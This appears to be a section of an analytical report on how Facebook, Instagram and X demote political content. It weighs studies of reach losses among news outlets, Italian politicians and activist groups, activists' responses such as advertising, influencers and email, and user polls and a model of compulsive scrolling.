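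Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained in those weeks. The researchers had divided the 40 outlets into thirds using ratings from fact-checkers and similar organisations. Low-quality outlets had also lost the most during the years of suppression, which had brought all three groups down to similar levels. This seems to contradict Meta's internal finding that trusted publishers suffered more, but Meta's documents describe views during a few months of blanket demotion by topic, while the study counts reactions over several years. A rule against sensitive topics would affect any outlet that covers public affairs, whereas giving less weight to comments and shares should mostly hurt outlets that rely on provocation. If comments and shares regained some weight in 2025, those outlets would benefit first. This would reconcile the findings, though nobody outside Meta can confirm it.

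### What happened to Italian politicians

In *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, Giglietto (2026) studied politicians instead of newsrooms, with data on views as well as reactions. The data come from a Meta research library and cover 2.5 million posts by 901 Italian accounts from January 2021 to November 2025. The main group is 281 members of parliament who won seats in both 2018 and 2022. Because the same people were in office throughout, a change in their reach cannot come from a change in who was posting.

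Two statistical methods agreed on three lasting shifts, which divide the five years into four periods.

| Average per post, re-elected members | Views | Reactions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2021 | 53,368 | 948 | 227 |
| September 2021 to December 2022 | 26,079 | 669 | 140 |
| January 2023 to March 2025 | 14,869 | 397 | 111 |
| March to November 2025 | 34,918 | 1,200 | 370 |

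Views fell by 72% and then recovered to 65% of their starting level. Reactions fell by only 58%, and by 2025 they were 27% above where they had started. If Giglietto had counted only reactions, as the American study did, the members would have appeared to recover completely.

Reactions per thousand views rose from 18 to 27 during the suppression and to 34 after it. Facebook may now show these posts to fewer but more interested people, which would fit its promise of a more "personalised" approach. Advertising could also explain the rise. The library counts paid and unpaid views together, and people who see a post because a politician paid for it may be less likely to react. If members bought less promotion after 2021, views would fall faster than reactions. Giglietto doubts that advertising could account for a decline this large, but has no spending data to rule it out. In either case, reactions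 are an unreliable measure of reach. If the audiences of American news outlets changed in the same way, those outlets lost a larger share of their views than of their reactions.

The timing gives the policy explanation mixed support:

- The first fall came around September 19, 2021, ten months before Meta announced global use. Giglietto suggests that Italy was part of the expansion of October 13, but both methods place the fall before October 4. Either Meta started in Italy before it announced the expansion, or something else began the decline.
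- The second fall, in January 2023, is the statistically clearest of the three shifts and matches no announcement. Italy had voted in September 2022. Giglietto leans towards the idea that Meta suspended its policy for the election and then restored it, but Italians may simply have tired of politicians once the vote was over.
- The rise came around March 9, 2025, two months after Meta announced the reversal, which is about what a gradual rollout beginning in the United States would produce.

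The study has no non-political comparison group, so it can't show whether Italian football clubs or cookery Pages had the same fall and rise. The best reply to this objection is that a drift of Italians away from Facebook, or a slow loss of interest in politics, could explain the fall, but would have had to reverse just as Meta changed its policy to explain the rise. The same fall and recovery appeared among 202 prominent politicians outside parliament, whose views per post dropped by 57%.

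A fourth group is a rough check. It contains 146 pages and public figures that Giglietto calls "extremists", whose main themes are distrust of institutions and opposition to vaccines. Their views per post fell only slightly in September 2021, from 12,529 to 12,075, whereas a sudden collapse in Facebook use would have affected them too. But they are a poor substitute for non-political pages such as football clubs, because much of their content is political and Facebook may already have been demoting them for misinformation.

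### Reach per post and reach per week

The extremist pages also show why average views per post can mislead. They had the smallest audiences per post, and by 2023–25 their average had fallen by 24%. But they were posting 62% more often, and their combined weekly views rose from 43.4 million to 49.3 million, overtaking every group of politicians. The re-elected members' weekly total fell from 127.5 million to 25.1 million, partly because they were posting about a quarter less.

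Giglietto suggests that the extremists may have been deliberately compensating for lost reach, but the timing gives some reason for doubt. Their posting did not increase in the first fifteen months after September 2021, and it kept rising after the reversal, to 140% above its starting level, while mainstream politicians' reach was recovering. The extremists' own views per post did not recover, so they may still have felt they had to compensate, but they may also have been growing for reasons unrelated to Meta. Reshares could also inflate their view totals, because the library counts each view of a shared copy as a view of the original post.

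A policy that lowers the score of each post does the least harm to those who can produce many posts with little effort. A page that recycles rumours can respond by publishing twice as many, but a tenants' association can't announce the same hearing ten times without annoying its members.

### Posts that nobody may have seen

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* seems to show that the 2021 policy did almost nothing. The study uses lists from 1,115 Americans of the Pages and groups they followed, and 193 million posts that a random tenth of those Pages and groups published between 2012 and July 2023. It predicts from earlier trends what would have happened without each of Facebook's changes, and compares the prediction with the actual posts.

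In the year after the 2018 change, politics made up a 15.5% larger share of posts than predicted, and by the fourth year its share was 22.1% larger than predicted. After the 2021 change, the number of political posts fell by about 0.5%, and their share did not change measurably. The paper concludes that the policy's effect on how much politics people saw was "likely negligible".

That conclusion does not follow from the data. The study counts what Pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. If Facebook had hidden every political post, the count would have stayed the same as long as the Pages kept posting. The paper acknowledges that it measures potential exposure, but then interprets the results as changes in what people saw.

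Its findings on publishing agree with those of the other two studies. The 40 American outlets also kept posting while reactions to their posts collapsed. Italian members posted less, but views of their posts fell far more. Most of the loss therefore arose after publication, when Facebook decided what to show and users decided how long to scroll. Ranking and competition from recommended videos both operate at that stage.

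The 2018 result combines a larger political share with almost the same number of political posts, which means that Pages published less of everything else than expected. Publishers of recipes and quizzes may have given up once Facebook stopped rewarding posts that people enjoyed without responding, while political Pages found that their arguments were still rewarded. If so, the change to the ranking objective altered what people chose to publish, an effect that a comparison of two feeds on the same day would miss. The method can't rule out political events as a cause, though, because the first year included the 2018 midterm elections and the four-year window included a presidential election and the Capitol riot.

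Giglietto proposes a more direct test of Meta's own account of the change. If Facebook reduced the weight on comments and shares for political posts, the link between a post's reach and its comments and shares should have weakened while the policy was in force and strengthened again after March 2025. A general shift towards entertainment would lower the reach of all political posts without necessarily weakening that link. The research library already holds the data for this test and for the missing comparison with football clubs.

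## How much reach have activists lost, and how have they responded?

Researchers have measured the reach of newsrooms and politicians much more thoroughly than that of activist groups. The most quoted figure for activists, a 65% fall across five Instagram accounts in 2024, comes from a method that produced an impossible loss of 119% for one of those accounts. There is better evidence of a large loss among Palestinian news outlets, though it doesn't establish the cause. Activists have adapted despite the limited data, usually sacrificing some accuracy, money or audience.

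### Five Instagram accounts

Accountable Tech, an American group that campaigns against large technology companies, asked five Instagram account holders for their reach figures after the app began limiting political recommendations in early 2024. The five were Hillary Clinton, the LGBTQ organisations GLAAD and Human Rights Campaign, the voter registration group Field Team 6, and @feminist, which posts explainers on women's rights and other causes. Together they had nearly 13.5 million followers.

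Accountable Tech's *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024) reports that five accounts' average reach per item fell by a mean of 6.5% of its first-week level each week, or 65% over ten weeks. The accounts supplied their total reach and the number of posts, reels and stories they had published in each of the eleven weeks from March 8 to May 24. For each account, Accountable Tech divided weekly reach by the number of items, fitted a straight line to the eleven averages, and expressed the line's weekly fall as a percentage of the first week's average.

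The individual accounts' losses were 13%, 35%, 70%, 88% and 119%. The last figure is impossible, because no account can lose more than all its reach. It arises because the method compares a line fitted to eleven weeks of data with reach in the first week alone, so an unusual first week distorts the result. Excluding that account lowers the average loss to 51%.

The first week was probably unusual. It began on International Women's Day, the morning after President Biden's State of the Union address, when accounts about women's rights and American politics had plenty to post and an attentive audience, so a return to normal would look like a decline. Instagram gives account owners only three months of figures, and Meta reportedly began applying the policy in the week of March 18, so the study has little more than a week of data from before then. It also has no comparison group, such as cookery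 accounts. The study counts stories, which disappear after a day and mostly go to existing followers, together with reels, which reach more people. An account that published more stories in May than in March would therefore show a lower average even if nothing else had changed.

In *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content* (Clanton, 2024), Meta's spokesperson similarly said that other factors might explain the decline and that reach often fluctuates. Accountable Tech sought participants across the political spectrum, but only left-leaning accounts volunteered. Its study therefore can't show whether conservative accounts fared any better.

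The accounts probably did lose some reach. Instagram's Adam Mosseri told Bloomberg that "we don't think it's our place to amplify political news", and posts that Instagram stops recommending should reach fewer non-followers. How much an account loses depends on what share of its viewers were non-followers. If followers kept seeing posts as before, as Meta promised, a 65% fall is possible only if non-followers had made up at least 65% of the starting reach. Instagram shows account owners the split between followers and non-followers, but Accountable Tech collected only totals.

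Ky Polanco, a participant and co-founder of @feminist, gave Clanton a more informative comparison: the account's average post reached about a million people, while its posts about abortion reached about 300,000. The account and its followers are the same, which rules out many other explanations. Polanco added that likes and comments had not fallen. This fits a limit on recommendations, since committed followers would still see the posts and react to them. But the numbers are rough, and posts about abortion may always have done worse with people who don't follow the account.

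### What everyone else lost

Instagram reach has also been falling for non-political accounts. Socialinsider's *Social Media Reach Has a 14% YoY Decrease on Instagram* reports that decline for brands. Think Digital's *Social Media Benchmarks 2026* summarises an industry report that found a 30–40% fall in unpaid reach during 2025, across every type of post. A campaign that lost a third of its reach that year may therefore have done no worse than non-political accounts.

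The broadest figures on non-profits come from M+R, a consultancy that collects data from its clients and others each year. Its *New and Selected Data* covers 216 organisations in 2024, the year Instagram limited political content. According to the accompanying *2025 Benchmarks Infographic* (2025), the typical organisation's total reach rose by 12% on Facebook and 35% on Instagram. These totals include advertising, on which the organisations spent 11% more than the year before, so they can't show how the reach of unpaid posts changed. Many participants are food banks, hospitals and wildlife charities, whose posts a political classifier might never have flagged. The figures do show that a non-profit with an advertising budget could still reach more people on Instagram while Meta was limiting political content there.

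### Palestinian newsrooms

The strongest evidence of a loss concentrated on one group comes from BBC journalists, who compared engagement with Facebook pages before and after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. They analysed more than 100,000 posts, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Speaks With BBC News About How Meta Restricts News* (2024). Arab News' *Facebook restricts war-related content in Palestinian territories, BBC investigation claims* (2024) reports that engagement with 20 newsrooms in Gaza and the West Bank fell by 77%, while engagement with 20 Israeli outlets rose by 37%. Engagement with Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, such as Al-Jazeera, rose by nearly 100%, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook ‘Restricted’ Palestinian News Content*. If the Palestinian newsrooms' engagement had grown at the same rate as the Israeli outlets', it would have been about six times as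 high.

Unlike the study of five Instagram accounts, this one has comparison groups, which rule out falling interest in the war and Arabic speakers leaving Facebook as explanations. But the comparison does not remove the effects of the war itself. Power cuts and internet failures in Gaza cut newsrooms off from many local readers and made reporting harder, while readers abroad may have turned to Al-Jazeera. These problems should have hurt outlets in Gaza more than those in the West Bank, so separate results for the two territories would help show how much of the fall they explain.

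The data also measure engagement, which can fall when reach doesn't. *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* (Nour, Tidy and Farag, 2024) reports leaked documents showing that Instagram moderated Palestinian users' comments more heavily after October 2023. If Facebook did the same, hiding comments would have lowered the newsrooms' engagement even if as many people saw their posts.

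Meta replied that any suggestion that it deliberately suppressed particular voices was "unequivocally false". That denies intent, but moderation can harm one group without anyone intending it. Human Rights Watch quotes an audit of Meta's conduct in an earlier conflict, which Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The audit concluded in September 2022 that Meta's actions in May 2021 "appear to have had an adverse human rights impact" on Palestinian users, including on their freedom of expression and political participation. Because Meta chose the auditor, it can't easily dismiss the finding as coming from hostile campaigners.

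According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's Response Letter to Human Rights Watch*, Human Rights Watch later documented more than a thousand removals affecting users in over 60 countries and blamed inconsistent enforcement and reliance on automated tools. Cases like these show that wrongful removals happen, and some are hard to defend. CJR's *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (2023) mentions press reports of a platform treating Palestinian-flag emojis as "potentially offensive". But a collection of complaints can't show how often pro-Palestinian posts are removed without a count of similar posts that stayed up, or whether they are removed more often than posts for other causes.

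Most of this evidence concerns removals and hidden comments. A platform could stop ranking by engagement tomorrow and still delete the same posts.

### An error on the day of the protest

On Saturday, October 17, 2026, the No Kings coalition held thousands of events across the United States to protest against President Trump and encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, its main Instagram account, which was its largest channel, went offline. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account came back after about 90 minutes, but that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) quotes the coalition's demand that Meta "ensure it never happens again — to any account".

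Meta apologised that evening and called the suspension an error. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. No Kings said it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Stone later gave a different explanation, saying security systems had detected a tool, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude, that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier volume. Even if No Kings posted little, this second explanation could be true, because software can read thousands of posts without publishing any. But Meta changed its explanation within days, which gives people little reason to trust either version.

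Legum describes the suspension as one of a series of errors affecting Trump's critics. In September, Instagram suspended Albanian groups that were protesting against a resort planned by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and Meta said it had disabled the accounts "by mistake". Two days before the No Kings protests, a court in Brazil told Meta to stop limiting the reach of President Lula, who was facing Trump's preferred candidate in a runoff election. Meta acknowledged restrictions on the accounts and blamed unrelated technical glitches. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and Meta did not answer.

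Conservatives have had this experience too. On January 10, 2024, Instagram deleted the account of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative organisation that had just posted graphics about Hunter Biden's failure to honour a congressional subpoena. According to The Daily Signal, Instagram banned the account at 8:49 a.m., the institute appealed at 9:10, and Instagram rejected the appeal at 9:16, then restored the account that afternoon after an outcry. According to The Federalist's *Meta Backtracks And Blames System ‘Bug’ After Nuking AFPI Instagram Over ‘Fraud’* (2024), Instagram had cited its rules on fraud and deception, and Meta then blamed a bug. Both organisations lost their accounts at a politically sensitive moment and got them back within hours, and neither has produced evidence that someone at Meta made a political decision.

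Mistaken account suspensions are common. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* (2025) describes thousands of mistaken bans of personal and business accounts, so it is easy to list wrongly suspended activists from any political side. But the errors may affect some groups more than others. A system that flags sudden bursts of activity will tend to suspend protest groups on the day of a protest, when a suspension hurts them most, even if nobody meant to target them for their politics.

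### Hidden, or everywhere?

The Cockroach Janta Party is an Indian youth protest movement that grew out of anger over leaked papers for a medical entrance exam. Its founder, Abhijeet Dipke, says it has no plans to become a political party, despite its name. In July 2026 police in Delhi used tear gas against its protesters, and clips of the clashes spread across social media.

Within a few days, people were making opposite complaints about Instagram. *Meta accused of shadow-banning Delhi protest content* (Gupta, 2026) reported that users had noticed a drop in reach and that Meta had marked some of the protest movement's posts as sensitive. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in said in its *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning* (2026) that the reasons for the apparent suppression were unclear. But Organiser's *How CJP protest content flooded Instagram feeds* (2026) reported that Instagram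 and Facebook were pushing protest content to people who didn't follow such accounts and had little interest in politics. Organiser is a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement behind India's ruling party, so it had reasons to dislike the protests. Meta denied favouring any ideology.

Both complaints can be true. A few dramatic clips could have spread to millions of strangers while a "sensitive" label kept other posts from the same movement out of recommendations. Because each user sees only one feed, an organiser whose video has stalled and an uninterested viewer who has just seen a fifth clip of tear gas will draw different conclusions about the same system. Neither can see how many people the movement's posts reached in total.

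Instagram also made the movement's account unavailable in India, but soon restored it. Shrivastav (2026), in *Cockroach Janta Party's Instagram Account Withheld In India Following Legal Request*, reports that Instagram's notice attributed the restriction to a legal request. In *CJP Founder Abhijeet Dipke Confirms Instagram Account Restored After Brief Legal Restriction* (2026), Shrivastav adds that neither Meta nor the government explained the restriction or its reversal.

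By the autumn, legal blocking had become the larger issue. Ali (2026), in *Now, Meta restricts reportage on Delhi Police crackdown on protesters*, reports that Meta cited India's IT Rules when it restricted several news outlets and independent journalists covering a protest. Mehrotra (2026), in *Shrinking reach, silent bans*, reports that the group SFLC.in recorded 51 blocked posts on Instagram, Facebook and X in July. In the first 29 days of October, it recorded 174 on Instagram alone, along with 59 restricted Instagram accounts. The October cases coincided with protests against the head of the election commission and its revision of the voter rolls.

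SFLC.in can count only the cases it learns of, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Individual cases are much easier to verify than shadowbans, however, because users in India can't open a blocked post at all. Raghav Trivedi, a journalist with 772,000 followers, told Mehrotra that Instagram was blocking new videos within 30 to 35 minutes of upload. Once a video was blocked, its feed ranking could no longer affect its reach in India.

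### Telling a shadowban from a loss of interest

An organiser whose reach has fallen by 60% usually wants to know whether the platform caused the drop. They can often tell from a breakdown of the total, but not from the total alone. In the invented example below, a campaign's posts normally reach 4,000 followers, 5% of whom press "like", and 6,000 strangers, 2% of whom do. Each of three different causes then reduces the total reach to 4,000.

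| Cause of the fall | Followers reached | Strangers reached | Likes | Likes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal post) | 4,000 | 6,000 | 320 | 3.2 |
| Platform stops recommending the posts | 4,000 | 0 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Platform demotes the posts in every feed | 1,600 | 2,400 | 128 | 3.2 |
| People become half as likely to press "like" | 2,800 | 1,200 | 82 | 2.1 |

When a platform stops recommending activists' posts to people who don't follow them, the share of viewers who respond rises, because the remaining viewers are followers. When interest in the posts falls, that share drops, and the ranking system then shows them to fewer people because it predicts fewer responses. Demoting the posts in every feed would probably raise the share only a little, because the people who still see them would be the keenest supporters.

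The abortion posts from @feminist resemble the second row of the table if their likes held steady, as Polanco says. The BBC's data can't be placed in the table because they include reactions but not views. Accountable Tech's data have the opposite problem, because they include reach but not reactions. They also don't separate followers from strangers.

Timing also helps distinguish a platform rule from fading interest. If many unrelated accounts that cover the same subject all lose reach among non-followers on the same day, and no news event explains the drop, a rule is the most likely cause. Interest usually fades over days or weeks, and at different speeds for different groups.

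An organisation can also run an experiment. Before each announcement, the tenants' association could toss a coin to decide whether to mention the council vote or simply invite people to "a meeting about your building". Choosing at random prevents the more newsworthy announcements from systematically getting one wording. But reach also varies by chance. Suppose about two-thirds of the association's posts reach between 0.37 and 2.7 times as many people as its typical post, for no identifiable reason. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that halves reach, it would need about 33 posts with each wording, which would take eight months at two posts a week. Detecting a 20% loss would require more than 300 of each and take six years. Small groups can't test the suspicion on their own, but a hundred of them pooling their posts could do it within weeks.

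In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) used view counts to study two collections of posts from X, about 17 million on military aid to Ukraine and 35 million on the 2024 US election. They adjusted each post's views for its author's popularity, then compared types of post, individual accounts and whole communities. They found no sign that X systematically penalised any topic, viewpoint or community. Median visibility for posts with links to other websites was about eight times lower than for posts without them in the Ukraine data, and four times lower in the election data. Posts with links were less visible regardless of the politics or reliability of the linked source.

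The result for links strengthens the case that X limited the reach of posts linking to other sites, because it is based on views, while Buffer's earlier figures covered only reactions. It still doesn't show whether X had a rule against links or its software had learned that people seldom respond to them, though a campaign promoting a petition loses the same reach either way.

The results for individual accounts are harder to interpret. Donald Trump's median visibility was about four times Kamala Harris's, and The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian newspaper, had about twelve times the median visibility of the Russian state outlet RT. Galeazzi and colleagues think such gaps may point to intervention by the platform. But an account that posts constantly spreads its followers' attention over more posts, and some accounts have more eager followers than others. Adjusting for popularity does not remove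 either effect.

Conservatives have made the opposite claim about X. *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (Schneider, 2025), from the conservative Media Research Center, argues that the platform still boosts Democrats in Congress and holds back Republicans, nearly three years after Elon Musk bought it. A gap between the parties' visibility would need the same adjustments as the gap between Trump and Harris before it counted as evidence of favouritism. It would also have to be reconciled with the audits of X's feed in 2022, 2023 and 2024, which all found that ranking favoured the right.

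### Angrier posts and disguised words

Organisers who believe that a feed rewards argument may post more argumentative content. The Polish party that moved to 80% negative posts after Facebook's 2018 change was not alone. According to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), the company's researchers found that publishers and political parties were "reorienting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism".

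The tactic can make posts less accurate. A rent rule with three exemptions is hard to turn into an insult, so activists leave the exemptions out. The tactic can also lose an audience, because platforms now count signs of annoyance against a post, and a reader who presses "not interested" may not see later notices either. It has probably become less effective on Facebook since Meta reduced the weight of comments on political posts, though Meta has not disclosed the current weights.

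Entertaining content suits some causes better than others. In M+R's data for 2025, wildlife and animal charities had an average of 59,000 Instagram followers, compared with 23,000 for rights organisations. M+R attributes the difference to the appeal of animals such as baby elephants. A tenants' association has no such subject to show, and people who follow it for jokes may not turn up for a hearing. Rights organisations can still gain followers on entertainment platforms, however. Their TikTok followings grew by 44% that year, while those of the animal charities hardly grew.

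Other activists try to keep platforms from recognising their posts as political. They write "P@lestine", post a watermelon because its colours match those of the Palestinian flag, or say "unalive" when they mean "kill". This may defeat a filter that looks for particular words, but a system that learns from examples can learn the substitutes too. Users can't easily tell whether the substitutes work, because they don't know how many people the plain wording would have reached. People who search for the ordinary word won't find the post, and newcomers may not understand it.

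At a press conference in November 2026, Dipke mocked the practice. The New Indian Express' *‘Only Modi promoted, over 5 million posts removed’* (2026) describes how Dipke put up a photograph of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and played a song praising him, explaining that Instagram might then leave the video alone. Dipke also alleged that the platform had removed more than five million political posts between January and June. SFLC.in's records contain only a few hundred cases, and Dipke's allegation alone is little reason to believe the much larger figure.

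Egyptian news outlets facing penalties on social media have limited their coverage of Gaza, handled it selectively, or withheld real photographs of events, according to an account published by Free Press Unlimited, a press freedom organisation. This may keep their pages in good standing, but their readers learn less about the war. Studies that count removed posts also miss this effect of moderation, because a photograph that an editor never published leaves no record on the platform.

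### More posts, and other people's followers

A group can make up for lower reach per post by posting more, as the Italian extremist pages did, but most non-profits lack the staff to do this. M+R's participants had an average of six people doing all their digital work in 2025, from fundraising emails to the website, and at most organisations that team stayed the same size or shrank. Frequent posting also carries a risk if Meta's first explanation of the No Kings suspension is correct, because its automated systems may treat a busy day of campaigning as abuse.

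Many organisations reach people through influencers instead. In 2025, 58% of M+R's participants worked with influencers, all of them on Instagram and 72% of them on TikTok. About three-quarters of these programmes included calls to action, such as volunteering. Influencers suit platforms that match posts to likely viewers, because they already know how to make videos that the software will spread. A third of the organisations with influencer programmes relied entirely on unpaid help, which M+R's Ankur Asthana considers a mistake. Asthana cites reports that funders on the right sometimes pay influencers ten times as much as progressive organisations do. Paying an influencer doesn't give an organisation control of the audience, however, because the influencer keeps the followers and can move on to promoting another cause or a commercial brand.

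Leaving a platform is the most drastic response. Only 54% of M+R's participants used X in 2025, and 31% of those planned to leave or wind down their accounts. M+R warns against comparing its annual editions, because the participants change, but it describes the fall in X use as marked. For many organisations the decision is as much about Elon Musk as about reach. Rights groups lose the most by leaving, since they averaged 39,000 followers on X, while the average non-profit had about 1,000 on Bluesky. Organisations that leave also give up a feed whose ranking increased activists' share of what people saw in 2023, although the gains may have gone mainly to famous activists.

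### Paying to be seen

Activist groups can avoid the ranking of unpaid posts by advertising, for as long as their money lasts. In 2024, M+R's participants paid an average of $3.20 for each new contact gained through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and $17.40 on TikTok. At $3.20 each, 200 new contacts would cost a tenants' association $640, but it would probably pay more because a campaign about one city's rents has to find supporters in that city. Hunger and poverty organisations paid $7.37 per contact across all platforms, against an average of $2.09, and M+R suggests that this is because food banks have to look for supporters in one area.

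Paying for reach works only if the platform accepts the advertisement. Legum reports that X banned advertisements for *Musk*, a critical documentary about its owner, and that TikTok permanently barred the film's distributor from promoting it there. TikTok's rules prohibit advertisements about current public officials, but Musk is a private businessman. Meta also rejected the film's advertisements at first, then called the rejection an error.

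Campaigns in the European Union have largely lost the option of buying online advertisements. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements there in autumn 2025, when a new EU regulation on political advertising came into force. The regulation requires advertisements to be labelled with who paid for them, and it restricts the use of personal data to choose who sees them. Both companies said the rules were too uncertain or too difficult to apply. Meta's ban also covers "social issues", so it affects charities and campaigners who never mention a candidate.

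Politicians and activists in the EU can still post without paying, but they now depend more on how feeds rank their posts. A well-known party can cope with this more easily than a new group with no followers. The withdrawal of paid political promotion also removes a useful way to check for suspected demotion. An organisation could buy a known number of views for a post and compare the response with the response to the same post in unpaid feeds. If the paid audience liked the post just as much, low interest would be a poor explanation for its low unpaid reach.

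### Lists that no feed ranks

Email and text messages reach supporters without passing through a feed, and an organisation that loses its Instagram account keeps its contact list, which is why campaigners often ask people to sign up for something. The income from email is modest. M+R's participants raised $58 per thousand fundraising emails in 2024, 10% less than the year before. Their email revenue rose by 16% in 2025, when cuts in US federal funding alarmed many donors.

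Mailing lists also shrink unless organisations keep adding subscribers. In 2024 the typical list lost 15% of its addresses but gained enough new ones to end the year 3% larger. At those rates, an organisation with 10,000 subscribers would need about 1,800 new ones a year, and feeds are one of the main places to find them. Recruiting them all through Meta's advertisements would cost about $5,800. Search engines also bring in visitors without charge, but M+R found that unpaid search traffic to non-profit websites fell throughout 2025, which it attributes to AI-written answers that people read instead of clicking through to a site.

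Email also has gatekeepers, namely spam filters and a small number of large providers. Counts of opened emails are an unreliable measure of readership because, since 2021, Apple's privacy software has automatically opened messages sent to people who use its mail app. Among organisations that could distinguish automatic opens from human ones, machines accounted for 64% of all recorded opens. A tenants' association that gives up on Facebook because it can't tell who saw a meeting notice will have much the same trouble with its email newsletter, at least until it can count attendance at the meeting.

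## Do users want less politics in their feeds?

When activists complain about lost reach, social media companies reply that most people don't open the app for politics. Surveys support this claim and also show that many users are tired of political arguments. But the main polls covered politics in general, so they can't show whether users would mind hearing about a rent vote in their own city.

### The platforms' case

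In January 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that people didn't want "politics and fighting to take over their experience", according to Social Media Today. In February 2024 Meta said it had reduced political content on Facebook because users had told the company they wanted less of it (NPR, 2024).

In independent surveys, more people say they use these apps for entertainment than to keep up with politics. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram* (2024) reports a March survey of 10,287 adult internet users. Keeping up with politics was a reason for 59% of X users, 36% of TikTok users, and 26% each of Facebook and Instagram users. Entertainment was a reason for 95% of TikTok users and about three-quarters or more of users on the other three platforms.

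Political fatigue also grew before Meta acted. In 2016, 37% of US social media users were worn out by the amount of political content they saw, and 20% liked seeing lots of it, according to infoDOCKET (2016). By 2019, the figures were 46% and 15%, according to TheWrap's *Number of Social Media Users ‘Worn Out’ by Political Talk Up 9%*. In 2020, 55% were worn out, and seven in ten users found it stressful to talk politics online with people they disagreed with, according to Pew Research Center's *55% of U.S. social media users say they are ‘worn out’* (2020).

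Users' behaviour seems to fit the claim that they want less politics. Meta began to promote recommended videos as it cut back politics, and Social Media Today credits those videos with raising time spent by 7% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in a year. People who want politics can follow political accounts, whose posts Instagram's 2024 limit was not supposed to affect.

That last argument is the weakest, because following accounts is a poor way to control how much politics a feed contains. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* reports that 13.6% of posts were political even on Facebook Pages with no apparent connection to politics. Someone who unfollows every campaigner will therefore still see political posts from Pages such as a gardening club's. The feed may also never show users the notices of a tenants' association they follow.

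### What the polls asked

The "worn out" question is about quantity, so it does support the platforms' position. EMARKETER's *US Social Media Users Who Are Worn Out* (2020) describes it as a question about how many political posts and discussions people see. The 2020 survey took place in July of a presidential election year, during a pandemic, but those conditions can't explain the rise between 2016 and 2019.

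However, many people had no strong complaint. The 2016 figures leave 43% of users who were neither worn out nor keen, a larger share than either group. In 2019 the share was still 39%. The question also covers all social media together, although platforms differ greatly in how much political content users see. In 2024, only 36% of Instagram users told Pew Research Center that they saw at least some political content there, compared with 74% of X users. It is therefore unlikely that most Instagram users were tired of the politics on Instagram.

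More recent polls measure more directly what bothers people. For *Many Americans say a sizable share of their social feed is negative*, Verasight asked 1,000 people in early 2025, "what amount of your social media feed is negative and/or distressing?" Half chose the midpoint of the scale or higher. But the question doesn't mention politics, so the answers could also reflect other distressing content, such as car crashes.

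In June 2025, Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media* found that 8% of adults often took part in political discussion on social media and 33% did so occasionally. Most of the rest said "no" or "never". A ranking system that learns from comments on political posts therefore learns mainly from a minority, some of whom enjoy arguing. People who read the same posts without commenting have much less influence on it.

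### When users asked for politics

Meta changed its account of what users wanted in January 2025. Adam Mosseri wrote that "a lot of people have been very clear that they want this content" when he announced the return of political recommendations on Instagram and Threads, according to The Washington Times. In The Verge's *Threads and Instagram are for politics now, says Adam Mosseri* (2025), he adds that the demand came particularly from Threads users and was very different from the feedback of a few years earlier.

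Zuckerberg's claim and Mosseri's could both be true. If 15% of users like seeing lots of politics, that is tens of millions of people on a large platform, and they are the users likely to complain to its head about a limit. Threads also competes with X, which many people join for politics. But neither executive gave a figure, and nobody outside the company can examine the user feedback, so it is weak evidence in either direction. Each remark also suited Meta at the time, since the company was under attack for political content after the Capitol riot in 2021 and was trying to please an incoming president in 2025.

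### Why people scroll through things they don't want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why watching what users do, instead of relying on surveys, can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

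In their model, each user has a reflective self, whose judgement counts as what the user really wants, and an impulsive self. If a post hooks the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next post. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
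- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The average session length and the user's net benefit from a visit are then:

posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user wanted. The second part covers the extra posts the user scrolls through on impulse, each of which subtracts *W* from the net benefit and adds nothing to it. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stops visiting.

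Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, and a company tries two changes to its feed.

| Feed | q | p | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 10 posts to 14, so they look equally successful to the company, but one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the user's benefit. If *p* rises beyond about 0.83, the user quits altogether, even though measured session length had been rising until then.

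The formula for session length doesn't include the value of a post, *v*, so doubling the value of every post would not lengthen sessions as long as the user keeps visiting. This disadvantages a notice about a council hearing, which may be the most useful post in the feed but gives nobody a reason to keep scrolling.

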